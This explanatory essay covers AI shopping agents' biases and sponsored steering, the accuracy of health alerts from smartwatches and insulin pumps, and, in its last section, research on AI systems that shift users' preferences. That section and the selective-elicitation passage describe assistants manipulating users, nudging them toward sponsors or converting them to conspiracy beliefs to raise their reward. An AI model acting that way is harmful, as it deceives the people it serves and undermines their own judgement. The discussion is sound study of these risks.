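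Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), at Columbia University and elsewhere, built a more realistic shop page for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, with eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, so any consistent effect of position had to come from the agent. The agents' only instruction was to choose a good product for a typical person.

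The researchers then estimated a score, $U_j$, for each product, which adds up the effects of all these features. The chance that the agent chooses product $j$ is:

$$\Pr(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and the price contributed $-1.623\times\ln(\text{price})$. A product that moved from the bottom row to the top could cost $e^{1.224/1.623}\approx2.1$ times as much and keep the same score. The same move offset nearly a doubling of the price for GPT-4.1, but an increase of only about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

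Labels and ratings also affected which products the agents chose. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label, which represents the shop's endorsement, raised this to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. A rating a tenth of a star higher raised it from 10% to between 15.4% and 20.3%.

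The shopping agents sometimes missed a better offer. When the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. A product's position also affected the agents' choices. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference, and the effect also appeared when the agent received a plain list of products instead of a web page. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so a customer could start getting different products without changing anything herself.

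Sellers can take advantage of these tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The new description had no significant effect in three-quarters of the tests, but the average gain in market share was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent, and the largest gain was 23.6 points.

These results come from 2025 models, and the study had no human comparison. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a later test, also found that agents tended to choose the first product in a list, and they nearly always did when prices were equal. But for models whose choices responded to price, being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2%. It offset a difference of 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Nova Micro. Position may therefore mainly break ties for some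 agents, while for others it can outweigh a large saving. The two studies' setups were too different to show whether agents improved between them.

### Who is the assistant working for?

The company that runs a shopping assistant may also run the shop, sell its own brands and take payment from advertisers. Will Haire, who heads a marketing agency for online merchants, told Modern Retail that using Amazon's Auto Buy "feels a bit like handing the casino your credit card". He also thought an easier checkout would benefit both Amazon and its sellers.

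Some commercial influence is documented. Techlicious reports that Alexa for Shopping includes sponsored products in its recommendations, and that Amazon promises to show them only when relevant. Amazon also says that Alexa's shopping suggestions draw on conversations people have with it at home. In an example from The Daily Upside, someone who talks to her Echo speaker about taking up baking may later get suggestions for cake pans.

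A "Sponsored" label doesn't necessarily protect a customer whose agent is less likely to choose products with that label, because the advertiser may also get a better position on the page. Based on estimates by Allouah and colleagues, suppose a bottom-row product with a 10% chance of selection moved to the top row and gained the label, while everything else on the page stayed the same. Its chance of selection would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, about 20% with GPT-4.1, and only about 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

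An assistant that talks to its user can also persuade her. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a real catalogue using either an AI assistant or an ordinary search page. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the 2,012 participants in two experiments chose sponsored books substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when a search page displayed them prominently. But when participants could either keep the book or take $1, the groups didn't differ significantly. The experiments therefore show that the assistant steered people's choices, but not that people ended up with books they valued less.

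*Selective Elicitation* examines a less visible method, in which an assistant favours a sponsor through the questions it asks. If the sponsored headphones have good sound but a weak battery, the assistant could ask about sound quality and never mention batteries. The recommendation would then follow from the user's own answers. The paper used simulated shoppers, so its results are evidence that the method is possible, but not that any company uses it.

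Users may be able to counter some of the influence of sponsorship. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect of sponsorship on all of them, except when the sponsored product could harm the user. But the user has to know to make the request and be taking part in the conversation, and a scheduled purchase runs without her.

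There is much less evidence about own brands. A shop that earns more from its own coffee than from other brands has a reason to recommend it, but that doesn't prove it does. In Allouah and colleagues' study, the agents never chose the stapler from Amazon Basics, one of Amazon's own brands. Those agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the result doesn't show how Amazon's assistant treats Amazon's products.

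Smart displays and fridges with screens can show advertisements as well as place orders. An owner can see and ignore an advertisement for a brand of milk on her fridge door. But if the brand could pay to become the fridge's default choice, she might never learn that anyone had influenced the order. None of the experiments above tested a fridge or Alexa for Shopping, so this hidden influence on automatic orders is only a suspicion for now.

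How easily customers can be steered also depends on the function. With Auto Buy, the customer has already picked the exact product, so an advertiser can influence little except that choice. A Scheduled Action can have a vaguer instruction, such as adding healthy snacks for children to the cart every month, and Amazon's software then does the product research. The customer still has to check out, but she reviews a cart the software has filled and may not look for alternatives.

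### How many people use these services, and do they save money?

People seem much more willing to let software look for products than to let it buy them. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. A forecast by McKinsey and the retail association ICSC, which The Daily Upside cites, also suggests that people may use AI more to discover products than to buy them.

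OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 and ended it in 2026. Several retailers, including the online marketplace Etsy, said people weren't buying much through it.

Amazon's own figures are more positive. UA.News' *Amazon adds more than 100 shopping features to Alexa*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says that more than 400 million people used Alexa for shopping over 12 months, and that the number using its agentic features grew eightfold in 2026. The 400 million includes anyone who used the assistant, perhaps only to ask a question. The eightfold growth could be from a very small number, since Amazon didn't say how many people used those features at the start of the year.

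Amazon told investors in 2025 that customers who used Rufus, its shopping assistant, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that Rufus was on course to add more than $10 billion in annual sales. People who are about to buy something may be more likely to consult an assistant, so the 60% doesn't show that Rufus caused the purchases. Even if it did, the extra sales would benefit Amazon, but the figures don't show whether customers were glad they spent the money.

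Amazon also says Alexa for Shopping helps people save time and money, and Techlicious's reviewer expected it to reduce the cost of things people would buy anyway. Neither gives a measured saving. Suppose a customer sets Auto Buy to order $100 headphones when they fall to $70. If she would otherwise have paid the full price, she saves $30. If she no longer wants them and neither cancels nor returns them, she wastes $70. On average, she saves money only if the chance that she still wants them is above 70%. Slickdeals says coupons and promotional discounts don't apply to Auto Buy orders, so she might also have found a better price herself.

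## What goes wrong when devices infer health?

A wrong inference about someone's health can do far more harm than an unwanted pack of coffee that costs a household about $20, and how much depends on what the device does next. A sleep tracker shows its wearer a score in the morning, which she can ignore. A watch that finds signs of high blood pressure sends an alert, which may prompt her to see a doctor, who can check her blood pressure with a better instrument. An automated insulin pump changes how much insulin she gets, often while she is asleep, and nobody reviews its automatic doses before she gets them.

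### Sleep scores

Consumer sleep trackers typically estimate sleep from movement and pulse, then summarize the estimate as a score. Reading even an inaccurate score may affect how the wearer sleeps, whether or not she chooses to act on it.

Orthosomnia is an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (2025) traces the term to a report on three people who were preoccupied with tracking their sleep and felt unrested during the day. These cases do not show that trackers made the three people worse, because people who already sleep badly have more reason to buy a tracker.

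Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, explains how a sleep tracker could do harm. Sleep is partly automatic and depends on being calm, so someone who monitors her sleep closely and tries hard to improve it may keep herself awake. She may also worry about normal variation from night to night. If a low score after an ordinary night makes her anxious, she may sleep badly the next night and get another low score. The data would then be self-confirming, because seeing the first score helped cause the second.

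Estimates of how common orthosomnia is depend heavily on its definition. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (2024) reports rates of 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% among 523 people surveyed, depending on how much worry about sleep counted as excessive. To be counted, a person also had to own a sleep tracker, have symptoms of insomnia and not have severe general anxiety. This definition includes people whose insomnia began years before they bought a tracker, so the survey can't show how many people trackers have harmed.

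A study of runners in the 2016 London Marathon found that those who used sleep trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time* suggests that tracker users may have been trying too hard to sleep well, or that the trackers of the time gave them inaccurate feedback. Dissatisfied sleepers may also have been more likely to use a tracker. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run an experiment that shows people sleep scores unrelated to how they slept.

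*Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* reports that the evidence so far suggests tracking has both good and bad effects. A tracker may therefore help one person keep regular hours and give another something new to worry about. An average across all users could hide both effects.

### The arithmetic of alerts

An alert makes a more specific claim than a score, so researchers can check how often it is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. But someone whose watch has just sent an alert wants to know how likely she is to have the condition. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of a device's alerts that are correct:

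$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+(1-c)(1-r)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ is the specificity, and $r$ is the share of wearers who have the condition.

In this invented example, one million people wear a watch, 1% of them have a condition, and the watch detects it with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
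| Alert | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| No alert | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 31% of the alerts are correct. The watch wrongly alerts just 2% of healthy wearers, but they outnumber wearers with the condition 99 to 1. If 10% of a million wearers had the condition, the same watch would give 90,000 true alerts and 18,000 false ones, so 83% would be correct.

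People who get no alert have good reason to feel reassured, because in the table only about one in 970 of them has the condition. The lack of an alert would be much less reassuring if the condition were common and the watch often missed it.

### Heart rhythm

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. An Apple Watch can look for it in the background by checking the pulse with a light sensor. The wearer can also check for it by using the watch to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity.

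The Apple Heart Study was an early, large test of the light sensor. According to *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (2026), it demonstrated the method's accuracy, but the participants were healthy volunteers who owned the first few generations of the watch. The study's results may not apply to people with heart disease or to newer watches.

The ECG feature's reported accuracy is high but varies. Internal validation found a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.3%. A later analysis by Shahid and colleagues, summarised in *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* (2026), pooled 11 studies with 4,241 participants and found a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 95%.

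Those seemingly small differences matter a great deal when few people have the condition. If one million people each took one ECG and 1% had atrial fibrillation, then based on the internal figures, there would be about 6,900 false positives, and 59% of positive results would be correct. Based on the pooled figures, there would be 49,500 false positives, and only 16% of positive results would be correct. Nearly all of this gap comes from the difference in specificity.

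Most people don't take an ECG at random, though. Someone who records one because her heart is racing is more likely to have atrial fibrillation than the average wearer. In a group where 30% have it, the pooled figures imply that 89% of positive results are correct. So the same watch can help a heart patient but mislead a healthy person who checks herself every morning.

Sensitivity may also differ between brands. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) reports sensitivities from 65.6% for Fitbit to 98.7% for Amazfit, with an average of 94.8% across all the watches. The Fitbit estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 52% to 77%. The studies behind these figures could also have used different patients and methods, so the figures aren't a fair ranking of the brands.

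Accuracy also depends on how researchers count recordings the software can't classify. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* (2025) describes a study by Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues, whose patients were waiting for a procedure to restore a normal heart rhythm. When patients could repeat an inconclusive recording, the Apple Watch had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 100%. When the researchers counted unclassifiable or poor recordings as errors, sensitivity fell to 66.2% and specificity to 73.4%.

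The software couldn't classify 27.9% of the first recordings, but after doctors reviewed the traces, only 1.6% remained unclassified. The watch had therefore recorded a usable trace in most of these cases. A user without a doctor to read it would have had only an inconclusive result, which might worry her even though it isn't an alert.

### Blood pressure

High blood pressure, or hypertension, is much more common than atrial fibrillation, so missed cases are a bigger problem. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of hypertension in adults without a diagnosis.

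The watch uses a light sensor rather than an inflatable cuff, and it never shows a blood pressure reading. About every two hours, the sensor records for 60 seconds how the blood vessels respond to heartbeats, and the software uses recordings made while the wearer is awake and sitting still. A neural network extracts patterns from each recording, and simpler models turn the patterns into a risk score. After 30 days, the software averages the scores and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold.

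Apple (2025) compared the alerts with readings that people took at home with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, twice a day for 30 days. Of the 1,863 people with enough data, 585 had hypertension, and the watch alerted 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Apple describes this as "nearly half", which somewhat overstates it. The watch correctly gave no alert to 1,179 of the other 1,278 people, a specificity of 92.3%.

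It did better with severe cases, detecting 53.7% of people with Stage 2 hypertension and 29.6% of those with the milder Stage 1. Some of the false alerts may have been useful. Of the 99 people who received one, 53 had blood pressure above normal but below the threshold for hypertension, and they might benefit from talking to a doctor.

Researchers at the Universities of Utah and Pennsylvania then combined Apple's results with national survey data to estimate how reliable the alerts would be for American adults. MedTech Dive reports that, overall, about 69% of those who got an alert would have hypertension, but so would about 21% of those who didn't. The percentages below come from the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026).

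| Group | Chance of hypertension before using the watch | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and older | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

When the watch alerts someone under 30 to possible hypertension, the alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Among 1,000 wearers aged 60 and over, about 450 would have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would miss about 265 of them and give about 42 false alerts, so missed cases are the greater concern in this age group.

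The estimates for each age group closely match what Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity would give. But Apple found that the watch had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so it may miss more young people with hypertension than the table implies and give fewer false alerts to those without it.

Apple set the threshold for its high blood pressure alerts to keep false alerts rare, knowing that this would miss more cases. Whether that was the right choice depends on what people do when they get an alert and when they don't. A lower threshold might be worth the extra alerts if a false one leads only to a few cuff readings, but Apple's choice looks better if it leads to months of worry or unnecessary treatment.

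False reassurance could undo some of the benefit. American guidelines recommend a yearly blood pressure check from age 40, and one every three to five years for younger adults with no other risk factors. A 62-year-old who skips her check because her watch hasn't alerted her would be relying on a device that misses most cases. Apple tries to prevent this by telling users during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert. The researchers estimated probabilities and didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check, so how often this happens is unknown.

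The watch's hypertension feature can still help people who would never have had their blood pressure checked. Apple cites an estimate that about half of the world's adults with hypertension don't know they have it, and the feature gives those who own the watch and avoid doctors a 41% chance of finding out.

Apple's figures also apply to a single 30-day period, but the watch starts a new evaluation every 30 days. Over 12 periods, a healthy wearer's chance of at least one false alert would be 7.7% if the watch made the same judgement every time, and 62% if each period were independent. The true figure is probably between the two, since a person's blood vessels don't change much from month to month. Repeated evaluation would also let the watch detect a larger share of people with hypertension over a year than in one month.

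### Indirect signals

The hypertension feature infers a medical condition from a related signal, the light that the skin reflects. Apple could test this inference because it had cuff readings from the same people. Without such a comparison, a number on a display may look certain but be a poor guide to the user's health.

In *A Smartwatch or Just a Watch?*, López-Ortiz, García-Chico and colleagues (2025) tested the KC08, a low-cost watch that displays blood pressure. Across 1,000 pairs of measurements from 100 people, the watch's readings of blood pressure, heart rate and blood oxygen all showed statistically significant differences from those of reference devices. Such differences can be small, but adjusting medication based on these readings would be an unnecessary risk.

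Better software may narrow the gap. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* describes a neural network by Liu and colleagues that estimated blood pressure from light signals, with average errors of 3.5 mmHg for the upper value and 2.8 mmHg for the lower. The researchers tested it on stored hospital records. A watch has to work on people who are walking, cooking or wearing it loosely, so the review still describes cuffless blood pressure measurement as an unsolved problem for consumer devices.

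Voice, movement and purchases are less direct evidence of a person's health than a pulse is. A smart speaker might detect a hoarse voice, but a cold, an evening of karaoke and a throat disease can all cause one. Motion sensors can show that an elderly woman stayed in bed until eleven, but not whether she was ill or had stayed up reading until three.

Inferring health from purchases has the same problem. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers have a condition that requires a gluten-free diet. Of these, 80% regularly buy gluten-free bread, and so do 5% of the other customers. Among one million customers, 8,000 people with the condition and 49,500 without it would regularly buy the bread. A shopping assistant that inferred the condition from these purchases would be wrong about roughly six out of seven buyers.

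The assistant could get better results by combining several signals, such as the bread, a search for symptoms and a question about recipes. To measure the improvement, its provider would have to compare the inferences with actual diagnoses among customers in general, not only clinic patients, and most providers of shopping software have no diagnoses. The user may also never learn of the inference, in which case she can't get it checked as she could an alert from her watch. The accuracy of such an inference is a separate matter from whether the law treats it as health data.

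### How an automated insulin pump works

Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or none, and people with type 2 respond to it poorly. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can eventually cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much makes glucose fall, which can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness.

An automated insulin pump is a closed-loop device designed to keep glucose from going too high or too low. A sensor worn on the body measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus, for example, sends a reading to the pump every minute.

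Software then predicts where glucose is heading, because insulin takes time to work and the pump has to act before glucose gets too high. The Tandem Mobi, a small pump that people control from their phones, predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID System*.

Next, Tandem's software adjusts the pump's insulin dose every five minutes and can add a larger correction dose if it predicts that glucose will go too high. The user normally still requests insulin for meals, which is why the company calls the system a "hybrid" closed loop. The correction doses help when she forgets to request insulin for a meal.

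The last step applies safety limits. A pump can reduce or stop insulin when glucose is low, cap the amount it gives automatically, and sound an alarm if the flow seems blocked. If it has no usable sensor readings, it can return to a preset rate.

The formula below is a simplified, invented version of the dosing step. Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50:

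$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{predicted glucose}-110}{50}$$

If a woman's glucose is steady at 180, she needs 1.4 units of insulin. If her sensor reads 60 too low, the pump predicts 120 and gives only 0.2 units, so her glucose falls to 170. If the sensor reads 60 too high, the pump gives 2.6 units and her glucose falls to 50, which is dangerously low.

A real pump accounts for the insulin it has already given and keeps measuring, so it can correct many of its mistakes. But it can't correct a constant sensor error this way. If the sensor always reads 60 too low, the pump will hold the reading at 110 while her true glucose is 170, and its log will show excellent control. The data are again self-confirming, and she can discover the error only through her symptoms or a separate blood test.

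### Evidence of benefit

Randomised trials have found that automated pumps improve glucose control. Tandem Diabetes Care summarises two of these trials, both published in major medical journals in 2025, in an announcement about its t:slim X2 pump.

One trial compared the automated pump with participants' existing insulin treatment in more than 300 adults with type 2 diabetes. A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the pump and by 0.3 without it. Everyone wore a glucose sensor, so the sensor alone can't explain the difference.

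Among pump users who started with an A1C of 9% or more, A1C fell by 2.3 percentage points. Part of that drop may have happened without the pump, because people who join a trial when their results are unusually bad often improve. A fair comparison would use people in the other group who also started at 9% or more.

The other trial studied pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, for whom doctors recommend a narrower glucose range. Those who used the pump spent 12.6 percentage points more time in that range, or about three extra hours a day, than those who continued their usual treatment. The results of both trials are easier to interpret than a company's claim that a device saves time or energy, because each trial had a comparison group and measured a medical outcome.

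The trial in type 2 diabetes also found few episodes of low blood glucose and no cases of dangerous acid build-up. But trials of this size can't rule out rare faults. If a defect affected one user in 10,000, a trial in which 300 people used the pump would have only a 3% chance of including anyone affected. Most evidence about such faults therefore comes from reports made after the devices go on sale.

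### From a wrong reading to a wrong dose

The largest recent sensor fault involved Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors. In November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of these sensors gave readings below the true glucose level. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, people who trusted these readings for a long period might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

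The warning covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*, but all seven deaths occurred in other countries. Each sensor lasts about two weeks, so 3 million would supply roughly 120,000 people for a year. The injury figures count reports that link harm to the sensors, so they may include people who would have become ill anyway and omit cases that nobody reported.

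The harm the FDA describes comes from decisions people made themselves. But some of these sensors work with automated pumps, which would reduce or stop insulin after a low reading without the user's approval. The FDA didn't report how many of the injured people used such a pump. Abbott advised patients to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading didn't match their symptoms, but a sleeping person may not notice symptoms.

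Sensor problems have continued on a smaller scale. In November 2026, Abbott recalled a batch of a few hundred FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus sensors in France that could give wrong, late or missing readings. It had received no reports of harm by 6 November, according to Vidal's *Capteurs FREESTYLE LIBRE 2 PLUS*. Thieves also stole and resold two batches of G7 sensors that Dexcom, another sensor maker, had set aside for destruction, one of them because too many sensors had failed internal tests. Some of the stolen sensors reached pharmacies, according to Vidal's *Capteurs DEXCOM G7*.

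Software can also turn correct readings into a wrong dose. In February 2025, Tandem found a defect in how its pumps handled gaps in sensor data. When a sensor loses its connection, the software estimates the missing values from those on either side of the gap. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) explains that the estimate went wrong if glucose was above 255 at the start or end of a gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin.

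An invented example shows why the trend matters so much. Suppose glucose is 270 before a 20-minute gap and 250 after it. It is falling by one point a minute, so extending the trend in a straight line gives 220 half an hour later. If the software wrongly treats the earlier value as 230, it calculates that glucose is rising by one point a minute and predicts 280. Although the latest reading is correct, the pump would give 3.4 units of insulin instead of 2.2 under the simplified dosing formula.

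Tandem told affected customers to turn off the automatic adjustment immediately and use the pump with its preset doses. The recall covered only 85 Mobi pumps, but the FDA put the recall in its most serious class because the defect could cause severely high or low blood sugar.

But returning to preset doses isn't always safe. In March 2026, Beta Bionics issued a correction for 1,080 of its iLet pumps because delayed readings from a Dexcom G7 sensor could make them switch to dosing without the sensor. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), the pump then gave only background insulin and the meal doses the user requested. It no longer added insulin when glucose was high or held it back when glucose was low, unless the user entered a blood glucose value. A software update fixed the fault.

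When it is unclear what the user needs, an insulin pump has no harmless option, unlike a shopping assistant deciding whether to order coffee. Giving insulin, continuing at the same rate and stopping can each injure the user, depending on how their glucose is changing.

A cap on automatic insulin has a similar weakness. Insulet, which makes Omnipod insulin pumps, recalled some of its disposable Pods because a tear could let insulin leak out. If a user's glucose stayed high, the pump would keep adding insulin until it reached its limit, then alert her to check her glucose. According to a recall text reproduced by Beudamed, this alert responds to persistently high glucose and does not detect the leak. It might come long after the leak began, and the user would still have to work out the cause.

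Alarms can also do harm. In 2025, Tandem corrected a fault that made some Mobi pumps wrongly detect a motor problem and stop giving insulin. The company had received reports of four serious injuries by early November, according to MedTech Dive. A year later, a fault in the same model's blockage alarm made some pumps detect a blockage when there was none and stop the insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with these alarms, according to Newsroom America (2026). The company recalled certain pumps and issued new instructions for the rest.

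A false alert from a watch worries its wearer and perhaps leads to a doctor's visit. When a drug pump gives a false blockage alarm, it stops delivering a drug its user needs. After repeated false alarms, she may get used to restarting the pump without checking the tube, which would be the wrong response to a real blockage.

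## Can a device change what its user wants?

A user can notice and correct a device that has misread her needs, as long as she still wants what she wanted before. But if using the device has changed what she wants, which is called a preference shift, she may see nothing to correct.

Suppose a thermostat lowers the temperature of a living room by 0.1°C a week over a 25-week heating season, from 21°C to 18.5°C. The owner never notices the changes, gets used to each one, and by spring would choose 18.5°C herself, having saved money. If the thermostat had gradually raised the temperature to 23.5°C instead, she might be just as content but have a bigger bill, and its log would contain no overrides in either case.

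### Learning, persuasion and manipulation

Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but it is debatable whether her preferences have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how hard it is to define a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count hunger and mistaken beliefs as part of a person's preferences, but software that learns from behaviour can't reliably separate them from what the person wants. Their model therefore includes all of these in a person's "cognitive state".

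People judge a change in preference partly by how it happened. In ordinary learning, the device gives its owner experience or information and she draws her own conclusion, such as that she sleeps better in a cool room. In persuasion, it openly argues for one option. In manipulation, it changes her mind by deceiving her, exploiting a weakness or hiding what it does, so she has no fair chance to object. The thermostat that gradually cooled the house looks manipulative because it did so without telling her. If she had asked it in October to get her used to a cooler house, the same temperature changes would have been a service.

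Consent doesn't settle every case, though. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Moral education tries to instil fairness and self-control, and public health programmes try to make people want to stop smoking. Most people accept such influence even when nobody asked for it.

The way a question is worded can also affect what people say they want. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when its description gave the survival rate than when it gave the death rate, although the odds were identical. A thermostat that asks "Would you like to save £10 a month?" may get a different answer from one that asks "Would you like a colder living room?", even if both are proposing the same change.

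### Why changing the user can pay

Carroll and colleagues begin with a woman called Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier wishes or her present ones.

In a second version of the story, developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad eating habits until she no longer feels guilty about them. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

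To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues use a model in which the person's way of judging the system can change as the system acts. A system that tries to please her at every moment maximises:

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is what the system does at step $t$, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after, and $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state. $R_{\theta_t}$ is the score she gives the action in that state, and $H$ is the number of steps the system takes into account.

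In one worked example, a recommendation system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary self. Bob's scores depend on which of the two he is at the time.

| | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
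| Bob the conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 points at the first step and earns 100 at each later one. Over $H$ steps, the total is:

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

Leaving Bob alone for $H$ steps earns $10H$ points. Over two steps, that is 20 points, while converting him earns 0, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 30, so the system converts him. Over 30 steps, converting him earns 2,800 points and leaving him alone earns 300.

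The system can manipulate Bob without anyone programming it to, because its actions affect his tastes and changing them raises its score. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the change would raise her average score in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it.

In another case with the same scores, many people would welcome the influence. Diana is tired, lying on the couch and scrolling through her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. After it nudges her, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. A rule based only on scores must treat Bob's and Diana's cases alike. Anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs some other reason, such as a view about which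 of Diana's two states better represents her. People disagree about such views, which makes the boundary between help and manipulation hard to write into software.

### Looking less far ahead

Bob's system causes trouble only when it considers three or more steps, so one remedy is to make it plan fewer steps ahead. Krueger and colleagues argued for this in 2020, according to Carroll and colleagues. A system that plans only two steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has less time to make up for the reward it loses at first by changing someone.

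But a short-sighted system can also change people in ways that do harm later. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but leaves readers disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will serve it to anyone who isn't yet disillusioned, while a system with a longer horizon can account for the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Researchers had studied the problem in simulated recommendation systems before the Bob example. In 2022, Carroll and other colleagues used simulated users to show how software might use people's histories to estimate their tastes and how those tastes change. The same year, Farquhar and colleagues tried removing a system's direct incentive to change its users. This helps only if the changes the system still causes by accident are mostly harmless, and results from their simulated recommender suggested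 that they might not be.

### Why the first preferences are no safer

A designer could instead make the system keep serving whatever the person wanted at the start. Alice's assistant would then always refuse her fast food, even if she had recovered. The system would not turn an ordinary Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if Bob was already one when he started using it, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to lose interest.

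Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every year what he wants might not end it. If the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would probably ask for more of the same, and his answers would appear to confirm the preferences that the system had helped to maintain.

Serving a person's original preferences can also change them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he scores his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system could make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. By his original standard, this is a perfect result, with a score of 0. But Charlie now wants three units and worries about falling short, so he scores the same situation at −5. Carroll and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat implausible,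 but a wearable that got its user to walk more by making her anxious about her step count would raise the same question.

They compare eight rules for choosing which preferences a system should serve, and each has a fault.

| Rule | What the system serves | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | What the person wants at each moment | Changing her into someone easier to please can pay |
| Final reward | What she wants at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
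| Initial reward | What she wanted at the start | It can lock her in or make her unhappy |
| Natural shifts | What she would have come to want without the system | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | What she wants at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how her wants develop | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | What she wants now, ignoring the future | It can miss later harm, and the system is less useful |
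| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Only what every version of her would find at least as good as the system doing nothing | It may allow only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals and is meant to be the safest. Bob's ordinary self scores each conspiracy theory he is shown 110 points below being left alone, so the rule forbids showing him even one. It also forbids nudging Diana. Yet it permits making Charlie anxious, because every version of him would rather drink two units than one, and none of the scores covers the change from calm to anxious.

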